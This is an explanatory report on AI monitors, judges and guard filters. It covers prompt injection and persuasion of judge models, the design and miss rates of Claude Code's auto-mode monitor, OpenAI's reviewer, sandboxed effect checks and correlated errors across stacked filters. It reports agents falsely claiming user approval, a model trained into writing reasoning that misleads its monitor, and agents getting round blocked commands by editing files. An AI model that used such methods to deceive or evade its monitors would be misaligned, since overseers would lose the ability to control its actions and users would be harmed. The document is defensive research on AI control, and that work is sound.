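Requiring a fixed output format makes many failures easy to detect, since a reply such as an apology won't fit the format, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. In the *PolicyGuard* tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 always used the correct format but stopped 86.4% of the sensitive prompts, while the main classifier made frequent format errors but stopped 96.5%. A format that allows only "safe" and "unsafe" can also hide a refusal, because it forces the model to choose one of the two.

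Models with a scoring layer instead of a text generator, such as Anthropic's streaming classifiers, can't refuse or answer because they only produce numbers. But a classifier with fixed categories needs retraining whenever the policy changes, whereas *PolicyGuard* needs only an edit to a text file. A model sold as a classifier may also still be able to write prose, as the two guards that answered requests could.

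Free text needs a separate check for refusals. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) trained a small classifier to find refusals among the outputs of models asked to make texts less toxic. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a study in which models edited social media posts, used a language model to check whether each output could be a post. This check worked better than searching for typical refusal phrases, which can also appear in genuine posts.

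The most useful remedy is to record "cannot process" as a separate result. Bellibatlu and colleagues distinguish verdicts, refusals and unreadable replies, and calculate how their results would change if every refusal counted against the judge. Menezes and colleagues now report the number of graded answers beside each score. In a live system, a person could review the refused items. In the worked example, that person would read 200 items instead of 10,000, though most of the 200 would be harmful.

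A program can also send refused items to a fallback model. Retrying the same model may not help, since Claude refused the same two Portuguese questions whatever the answer was. A model from another company is more promising, because most judges in *JudgeSense* had no recorded refusals on the COVID passages. The fallback may be less accurate, and it receives an unusually harmful set of items. If it missed 20% of the 160 harmful items in the example, the total missed would still fall from 172 to 44, and the false negative rate from 43% to 11%.

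## Mediating models swayed by the text they review

A mediating model can return a correctly formatted verdict that is wrong because the text under review swayed it. Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder and incorrectly writes that the user approved this earlier. If the monitor accepts that claim, the deletion goes ahead. This can happen without an attack on the monitor, since the agent may have misread the conversation.

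### Why the text can change the verdict

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of judge models in security, define a judge as a function:

R = P(X, C)

X is the material being judged, C is the context (including the judge's instructions and criteria), and R is the verdict. The formula separates X from C, but a language model processes them as one text, which makes prompt injection possible. A reliable boundary between the two inputs would prevent prompt injection.

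The same boundary would not prevent persuasion, in which the reviewed text changes the verdict by how it presents the case. A judge has to let the text affect its verdict, or the review would be worthless. But the text often mixes facts that should count, such as the command an agent wants to run, with statements that should count for little on their own, such as the agent's assurance that the command is safe. Developers can train a model to disregard orders in the text it reviews. Teaching it how much weight to give a sensible-sounding explanation is harder, because some of those explanations are true.

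### Planted instructions

Al Masoud and colleagues went through 863 works on judge models, reviewed 45 in detail, and reported significant vulnerabilities. However, several of the attack studies they cover date from 2024, so the judges tested were much weaker than current ones.

Newer judges resist plain instructions in the text they review well. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent the same altered texts to eight systems, making 64,478 calls in total. The systems were five general models acting as judges (two from OpenAI and three from the Chinese GLM family), two small safety classifiers, and Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities for questions set in advance. When the systems moderated user requests, text that simply told the judge what to do, or offered an excuse for a harmful request, reversed at most 6% of any system's correct decisions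 to block.

Even 6% may overstate the effect, because the general models changed 4.0 to 8.6% of their verdicts when the researchers sent them the same unaltered text again. When asked to detect planted instructions, these models found 95 to 98% of them with no false alarms. Llama Guard 3, one of the small classifiers, found only 30%.

Other influences still change verdicts, and the strongest reversed up to 56% of a general model's correct blocks on user requests and 62% of Llama Guard 3's on phishing emails. Li and colleagues caution that some of the general model's reversals may be defensible. Llama Guard 3's are harder to excuse, because it always gave the same answer to the same email, so the added text must have caused the change.

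The results also depended on the task. One group of attacks never got a harmful request past Jev, but similar attacks made it pass 19 to 29% of the phishing emails it had flagged. The researchers suggest that a judge is harder to sway when it can check the text against a clear rule than when it has to weigh many small cues. Many mediating models have to weigh cues. For example, a list of forbidden subjects can't settle whether the user authorized an action.

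### Persuasion without instructions

An upstream model can mislead a monitor without an outsider's involvement. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to favour one kind of answer, such as recommending an immediate payoff over a larger delayed one. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote reasoning that made its answers seem to follow them, although nobody had trained it to deceive a monitor. In one case, it argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to oppose racism.

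The monitor in this experiment was the original version of the same small model, and it judged whether each answer respected the principles. Howe and Carroll counted the cases in which the monitor caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the answer after also reading the reasoning. That number rose over training in all five settings.

A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled in at most 2 of about 60 cases. That is encouraging, but the monitor was much more capable than the model it was checking, whereas companies often use a small monitor for a large model to save time and money. The count also leaves out cases in which the reasoning helped the monitor find a violation. OpenAI has found that its monitors do better when they can read the chain of thought, so hiding it from every monitor would be a mistake.

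Confident reasoning can also inflate a judge's view of an agent's work. In an experiment from *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a web-browsing agent wrote its reasoning in a confident, strategic style. It completed nearly the same share of tasks as before, but two judges overestimated its success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. One of the judges was GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges of answers about images and found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted their judgments about as much as text written to persuade.

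Judges that can check the facts can still be persuaded to abandon a correct verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect the files an agent had worked on. A casual, hedged remark that the agent might have failed reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. In 75% of Claude Opus 4.6's harmful reversals and 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, the judge had investigated and stated the correct conclusion in its own words before overriding it to agree with the remark. More investigation often went with more reversals, so a lack of information cannot have been the main cause.

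Researchers who study persuasion have to separate it from information, because changing a decision may be correct if a comment adds a new fact. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) therefore had a separate model reject any outside comment that stated a new fact about the case, gave an order or claimed authority. The rule and the facts then stayed the same, so any change to a correct decision was an error.

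Comments that passed this check reversed 34.7% of correct decisions by Jev and 47 to 67% of those by five other models that return only a choice or a score. In an earlier study cited in the paper, explicit instructions steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions, though on different tasks. The higher figures come from an attacker who could query the model up to 100 times per case and see its probabilities, so an ordinary customer arguing over a support ticket would have much less success.

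### What Claude Code's monitor reads

Anthropic designed one widely used monitor around this problem. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each risky action. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic concluded that many had stopped paying attention. In auto mode, introduced in March 2026, a monitor decides instead.

Most actions never reach the monitor. The software lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review the edits later. The monitor judges the rest, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project.

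For each decision, the monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the exact commands and their parameters). The software removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls, so the monitor never reads a sentence such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier".

Anthropic removes the tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them. The monitor can usually reach the right verdict without that text. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow it, the monitor can block the request because the user never asked for it, without knowing that the instruction came from a file.

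Anthropic also tried adding the agent's prose and the tool results, which made the monitor worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorized. The company did not publish the size of the drop. It suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing. Showing the monitor only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the monitor then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

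The design gives up provenance, the record of where a detail came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent moves to cancel job abc123. The agent may have looked up that ID or made it up, and the monitor can't distinguish the two cases. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep hostile text away from the monitor.

The company has since restored some of the missing context, but not the agent's account of it. According to its August 2026 post, software now checks directly whether a code repository is public or private, and whether a command such as "git reset --hard" would discard unsaved work, then passes the results to the monitor. The agent's wording has no effect on these results.

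Delegation creates another gap, because the main agent's instruction to a second agent appears where the user's message would normally be. A monitor watching only the second agent would treat anything in that instruction as authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the main agent delegates the work. It checks the second agent's actions again when the work comes back, since a planted instruction could have taken over that agent in the meantime, but this second check can only add a warning.

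Claude Code also lets users set a goal, and a model decides whether the agent has reached it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that this model runs no commands and reads no files, so it relies on what the agent has shown in the conversation. It can judge a goal such as "all tests in test/auth pass" because the test results appear there, but an agent can satisfy "finish the project" just by asserting that it has finished.

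### Two stages and their errors

The monitor works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict and is told to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. The second stage can overturn a block, but it doesn't cover actions that the first stage allowed.

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor:

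| Test set | Error measured | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives, after which the monitor wrongly blocks one in 250 harmless calls. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user.

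The reduction in false positives came with more misses. In more than half of the final misses on overeager actions, the first stage had correctly flagged the action and the second stage released it. The miss rate is uncertain because the set contains only 52 actions, and nine misses are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set was small because it included only actions that Claude had attempted in a real session and that someone had denied or later flagged.

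In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognized that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent prepares to overwrite the project's shared history. The monitor identifies the overwrite as dangerous but treats the request as permission for it. In other cases, the monitor took approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

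Removing the agent's prose could not prevent this mistake, because the user's own words misled the monitor. Removing those words too would make the monitor block actions the user wants. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic calls the system a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but concedes that it is arguably a step back for someone who reads every command carefully.

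### Anthropic's follow-up tests

Anthropic published further tests in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on several plans. It ran or commissioned all of them.

The largest study compared the monitor, auto mode, with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. In 800 cases, auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six cases the tester rejected a command that auto mode allowed. Testers also became less careful with practice, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

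The gap is too large to dismiss easily, but the testers worked in an environment built for the study, and people might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the test provides little evidence about unclear consent, which caused most of the monitor's misses.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

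Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the monitor, mainly by adding the repository information described above. The monitor's miss rate on the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

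Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. With it off, only 0.09% succeeded, which is two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. This is good evidence that the agents resisted these attacks, but very weak evidence about the monitor, because there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none were tailored to the agents in the test.

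### Independent tests of auto mode

Results from outside the company are less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear exact target, scope or risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with the correct one.

Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which the monitor never checks. When the usual command for a clean-up job was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file, and the miss rate for these jobs was 93%. Among the 160 actions the monitor did check, it missed 70.3% of the unacceptable ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. With both rates that high, making the monitor stricter or more lenient would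 not have solved the problem.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so they do not regard their figures as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. Their test also came out in April, before the August improvements. Their results fit Anthropic's account of the misses, since the monitor has the most trouble deciding what a vague request permits.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode's design with other companies' models, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. On 682 tasks that invite a harmful mistake, the harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. They also built 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. The rates on these tasks were 62.7% and 71.6%, a difference of nine tasks, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's own models might do better,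 but they would also be unable to find harm in a file that the monitor does not read.

Tailored attacks can also succeed where Anthropic's commissioned test found nothing. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he tried three variants five times each and succeeded in 60 to 80% of runs. Fifteen runs give only a rough rate, and Rehberger calls the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Willison (2026) adds in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few cases the monitor blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code.

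Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. By his account, the company offers auto mode for convenience and does not promise that the monitor will keep users secure. He recommends running coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network, so that a wrong verdict from the monitor can do less damage.

### A reviewer that reads more

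OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex, which works inside a sandbox. A reviewer model decides whether the agent may take an action that crosses the sandbox's boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer's input includes the user's messages, the agent's visible progress updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.

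A reviewer with this access could check whether job abc123 came from a real search. But it also reads text that may contain hostile instructions, and some of the agent's own account of its work. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that their reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections in three serious categories. They also report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They warn against relying on it to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make its requests look harmless.

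It isn't possible to tell from these figures which company made the better choice, because each used its own test set. The Trajectory Labs evaluation covered both products. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with the reviewer and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. The success rate was therefore about two-thirds lower with the reviewer, although the sandbox may have contributed. Claude's rate was lower, but the Claude models had already resisted nearly every attack without a monitor. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

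### Judging effects instead of descriptions

A monitor can also learn what a command does by running it where it can do no harm. Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that does this. Depending on a settings file, a standard command for clearing temporary build files may delete only those files in one project and the entire source code in another. A monitor that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases because the text is identical.

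Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, then runs the command in the workspace with the network disabled. It records which files changed, whether the command read any passwords, and whether it tried to connect to another computer. It then sends a short report of these effects to a model called the approver. If the approver accepts them, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

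Each of the 102 hidden-harm tasks has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table shows how the approver performed with different sets of information, compared with auto mode.

| Approval step | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Approver reading the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
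| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects observed by Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, an approver could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the safe twins. Predictions did not help, because they left the approver unsure about harmless tools. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in monitor with Caper, using the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on these tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the larger set.

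The method needs an isolated workspace and adds about half a second to each allowed command. Caper disables the network because the method cannot undo anything that leaves the workspace, such as a sent email. A malicious program might detect the test and behave well until later. Hostile text can also reach the approver, which reads the conversation, including shortened tool results. Wu and colleagues instruct the approver to treat all of this text as evidence, but neither of their test sets includes an attacker who adapts to Caper.

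### Quarantined models

Developers can also let a model read hostile text but restrict what it can pass on. This quarantined model has no tools, and the software treats its output only as data. A separate planning model has the tools but never reads the untrusted text.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the meeting date proposed in an email. The planning model sees only the user's request and plans to get the date from the email, check the calendar, and make the booking. The quarantined model reads the email and returns one value, and the software checks that it is a date. If the email also contains an order to forward the whole inbox, the software doesn't pass that order on, because the next step accepts only a date. *Urania*, the privacy system that describes conversations from a fixed list of keywords, limits the flow of text in a similar way.

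The restriction controls the form of the output, but the value can still be wrong. An email could get the quarantined model to return a false date, which the assistant would then book. The models that Wang, Chi and Jiang tested could return only a choice or a score, and outside comments still reversed at least a third of their correct decisions. A mediating model that can output only "allow" or "block" is already this restricted, and it can still let a harmful action through by wrongly returning "allow".

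Quarantine also makes the assistant less flexible, because the planning model has to choose the steps before the quarantined model reads the email. If the email offers three dates and asks for a preference, the plan won't cover it. The assistant cannot carry out a request like "do whatever this email asks" without letting the email direct it. If the quarantined model writes a free-text summary, the software must keep that summary from the planning model, because it may carry the hostile text.

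### Deciding without the outsiders' text

Wang and colleagues propose a defence that protects the decision itself. Let s be the original record of a case, A the additions from trusted sources, U the additions from outsiders, and d the model's decision. An ordinary system acts on d(s, A, U). Their system, the Provenance Gate, also computes the decision without the outsiders' text and returns that one:

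result = d(s, A)

If the outsiders' text would have changed the decision, the system holds the change instead of applying it. The formula for the result does not include that text, so nothing an outsider writes can alter the result. This gate needs at most one extra query, and it blocked every attack the researchers replayed against it. It does not correct mistakes the model makes when it sees only the trusted material.

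The drawback is that outsiders can't change the decision even when they are right. If a customer replies to a support ticket to say the fault has become dangerous, the urgency rating stays the same until a trusted source confirms the danger. The software also has to identify who wrote each part of the text, which may not be possible when a document has several authors.

Auto mode applies a similar principle by removing the agent's prose and the tool results before the monitor decides. Both designs need enough trusted material left to judge. An output classifier has none, because it must judge the upstream model's reply and so can't remove it.

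## Whether adding layers helps, and what no filter can do

Every kind of mediating model makes mistakes, so developers often add a second one to catch them. How much this helps depends largely on whether the two models make mistakes on the same texts.

### Two filters in a row

Suppose two filters check every text and either one can block it. Each misses 10% of harmful texts. A harmful text gets through only if both filters miss it, so if their misses are independent, 1% of harmful texts (10% of 10%) get through.

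More get through if the filters tend to miss the same texts. Let p be the share of harmful texts that each filter misses, and r the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are independent, and 1 means that both filters miss exactly the same texts. Then:

share missed by both = p² + r · p(1 − p)

At r = 0.5, the pair misses 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second filter catches almost half of what the first one misses, but it would catch nine-tenths if their errors were independent.

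The second filter also adds false positives, because either filter can now block a harmless text. If each blocks 1% of harmless texts and these errors are independent, the pair blocks 1.99%. If the filters' errors are correlated, the second filter adds fewer false positives but also catches fewer of the harmful texts that the first one missed. If the system blocks a text only when both filters flag it, adding the second filter reduces false positives but lets more harmful texts through. The table assumes the same correlation for false positives and for missed harmful texts.

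| Rule | Correlation | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | – | 10% | 1% |
| Either filter can block | 0 | 1% | 2.0% |
| Either filter can block | 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Both must agree | 0 | 19% | 0.01% |
| Both must agree | 0.5 | 14.5% | 0.5% |

Claude Code's monitor blocks an action only if both of its stages flag it, so the second stage removed most false positives but let more overeager actions through.

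An operator who wants fewer misses could lower the first filter's threshold instead of adding a second filter. Either change produces more false positives, but lowering the threshold needs no second model. A second filter should therefore be judged by whether the pair misses less than the single filter at the same overall false positive rate. Published comparisons often don't match these rates. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used safety classifiers to raise an alarm when a product's traffic changed. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, the best pair detected 48, and adding a third detected no more. The researchers did not adjust each classifier's threshold, so a higher rate of false alarms may partly explain the pair's two extra detections.

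### Longer stacks and shared causes

The benefit of using many layers depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

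Safety engineers often separate out the events that disable several barriers at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a formula for two barriers:

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) · q₁q₂

Here c is the probability of a common cause that defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are their separate failure rates the rest of the time. If c is 5% and each barrier otherwise fails 10% of the time, both fail in 5.95% of cases. A third barrier with the same weakness lowers this only to 5.1%, and adding more such barriers cannot bring it below 5%.

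*0%, 45%, or 99%* reports that two text-only guards blocked none of 100 harmful prompts because neither could read the form the prompts were in. Another text-only guard would not have helped with those prompts. A guard that could read that form blocked 99 of them.

The upstream model can refuse harmful requests itself, so it is also a layer, and it is easy to overestimate what a filter adds. In another of the paper's tests, a guard blocked 28 to 30 of 100 attacks, and the upstream model refused another 34 to 44 that the guard had let through. The guard therefore produced only 41 to 45% of the refusals. It may have added even less to safety than that, because the model might have refused some of the prompts that the guard blocked.

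### How often models make the same mistakes

Two filters can have correlated errors even if their developers never shared data or ideas, because some texts are harder than others. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a 2026 paper that examines the same question in systems that check agents' actions, credits this result to Eckhardt and Lee, who studied independently developed software. Suppose four-fifths of harmful texts are easy and neither filter ever misses them, while each filter misses half of the hard ones, at random and independently of the other. Each filter then misses 10% of all harmful texts, and both miss 5%, compared with 1% if their errors were uncorrelated across all harmful texts.

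Language models also share training data and methods, which makes them more likely to fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a larger set, answered by 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

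Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared a developer or underlying architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. On the 71-model set, a shared developer was associated with about 2 points more agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 points. A company that buys two highly accurate models from different developers may therefore get less variety in their errors than it expects.

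These percentages can't be used directly in the formula for two filters. A filter that can only allow or block has just one wrong answer per text, so two filters that are both wrong always agree. The formula depends on how often both are wrong on the same text.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two very accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. The measure, called CAPA, is:

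κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models would give the same answer, calculated from the probability each assigns to every option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

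Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without giving the judges an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues explain that a judge can mark a wrong answer as right because it would have made the same mistake. A mediating model should therefore differ from the upstream model it checks, as well as from the other mediating models.

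Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The models they tested are now old, but a test of much newer ones suggests the same. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with reference labels. The table gives results on 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of its judges | Average error correlation | Accuracy of the majority vote |
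|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| Five small open models and all six stronger ones | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |

The judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were the most accurate and had the most correlated errors. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The formula gives a similar ratio. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of items would both be wrong on 0.64% of items if their errors were independent, and on about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

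Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly counts as wrong on the same item. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors barely changed the correlation among ten open-model judges. Label errors could matter more for the strongest judges, because those judges make few real errors.

### Many judges, few independent opinions

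Correlation also limits what a large panel can achieve. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much independent information as this number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between them was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no panel with that correlation could be worth more than 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges had made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

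Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it appeared. When all nine agreed, they were wrong roughly 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and used the majority opinion of 100 annotators as the correct answer, so some of the shared errors were on items with no clear answer. Filters face such cases too, such as an action that may or may not fall within what a user approved.

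A different kind of model might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing two models that return only probabilities, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models that reason before giving a verdict. All the models checked essays, chatbot replies and other texts against the same written criteria.

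The two kinds of judge mostly made the same errors. When Jev made one of its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated these errors.

These shared errors nearly eliminated the gain from using the judges in sequence. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how accurate the results would be if Jev or the Decider judged every case and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the thresholds, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than with the best single judge. The arrangement could still save money, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much.

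Part of the problem may be the human labels. On six of the seven panels that used rating scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower average ratings than the human raters. The raters may have followed unwritten conventions that the models were never given. In that case the models were too strict by the raters' standard, but not necessarily wrong about the text. A second judge that is strict in the same way still can't correct the first.

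### Choosing a second model

Using a second model from another company does not reliably reduce the errit shares with the first. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with correlations of 0.40 among the Gemini models and 0.42 between strong models from different providers.

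They found a much larger difference between strong and weak models. The correlation between a strong judge and a small open one was only 0.07. For two filters with different error rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + r · √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose a strong filter misses 8% of harmful texts and a small open one misses 34%, matching the judges' error rates in those tests. If their errors have a correlation of 0.07, the pair would miss about 3.6%. Two strong filters with a correlation of 0.56 would miss about 4.8%, so the much less accurate partner would catch more of what the first filter missed.

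However, the small filter would be a bad choice for blocking text on its own, because it might wrongly block a third of harmless texts. It is more useful for sending doubtful texts to a slower check. Mixed panels have given inconsistent results for the same reason. The panel of eleven in the table above had the most independent information but was slightly less accurate than the three strongest models voting alone. On a second data set, where the strong models were right only about 70% of the time, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

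Giving a second filter different information may help more than building it on a different model. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies a standard result from statistics to checks on agents' actions. For any given information about an action, each miss rate has a lowest possible false positive rate, and no combination of filters using only that information can do better. Two filters that both fall short of this limit can still do better together than either does alone. Going beyond the limit requires new information, such as a record of what a command did in a test run.

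Even a second pass by the same model can help when it works from different material. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three ways to classify speakers in council meetings. The three versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. Between 24% and 30% of each version's errors were ones neither of the others made.

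Variety can help more when mistakes are less alike. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a classic experiment in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs. They had coding agents write 48 versions of one program and ran each on a million tests. Many failures were shared, often where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Still, taking the majority answer of three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it was more accurate than any single judge.

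Developers can measure the overlap directly by counting how often the candidate models fail together on a small set of examples with trusted labels, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. The set has to include the kinds of content the filters need to catch. Clio's privacy layers, for example, all did well on names and addresses but all let through diagnoses. Results on ordinary test cases are also little evidence of how a pipeline will perform against a determined adversary. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report in *STACK* that red-teamers defeated a layered pipeline whose classifier had stopped the standard attacks.

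### When a block changes what happens next

The arithmetic above treats each text as fixed, but an agent usually tries something else when it is blocked. Ray reran an agent on 949 tasks containing planted attacks, with and without a small model that could block its actions. The small model reduced the attacks' success rate from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it did so by blocking 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

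A less restrictive gate blocked 12% of calls, and the attack rate with it was 3.2%, not clearly different from the rate with no gate. Both gates also caused some attacks to succeed that had failed without them. In a paired test of 389 tasks with the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. A developer therefore has to test the agent with all its gates running, because error rates measured on stored actions can't predict what the agent will do after a block.

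### Prompts that a faster filter cannot recognize

Some limits apply however many filters a developer adds. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no sufficiently fast filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They assume that:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. Otherwise the developer could use the filter in place of the model, and would also need some way to make the filter itself trustworthy.
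- The filter's developer can try prompts on the model during training, but the filter cannot inspect the model's internal workings in use.
- Harmless prompts vary widely, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
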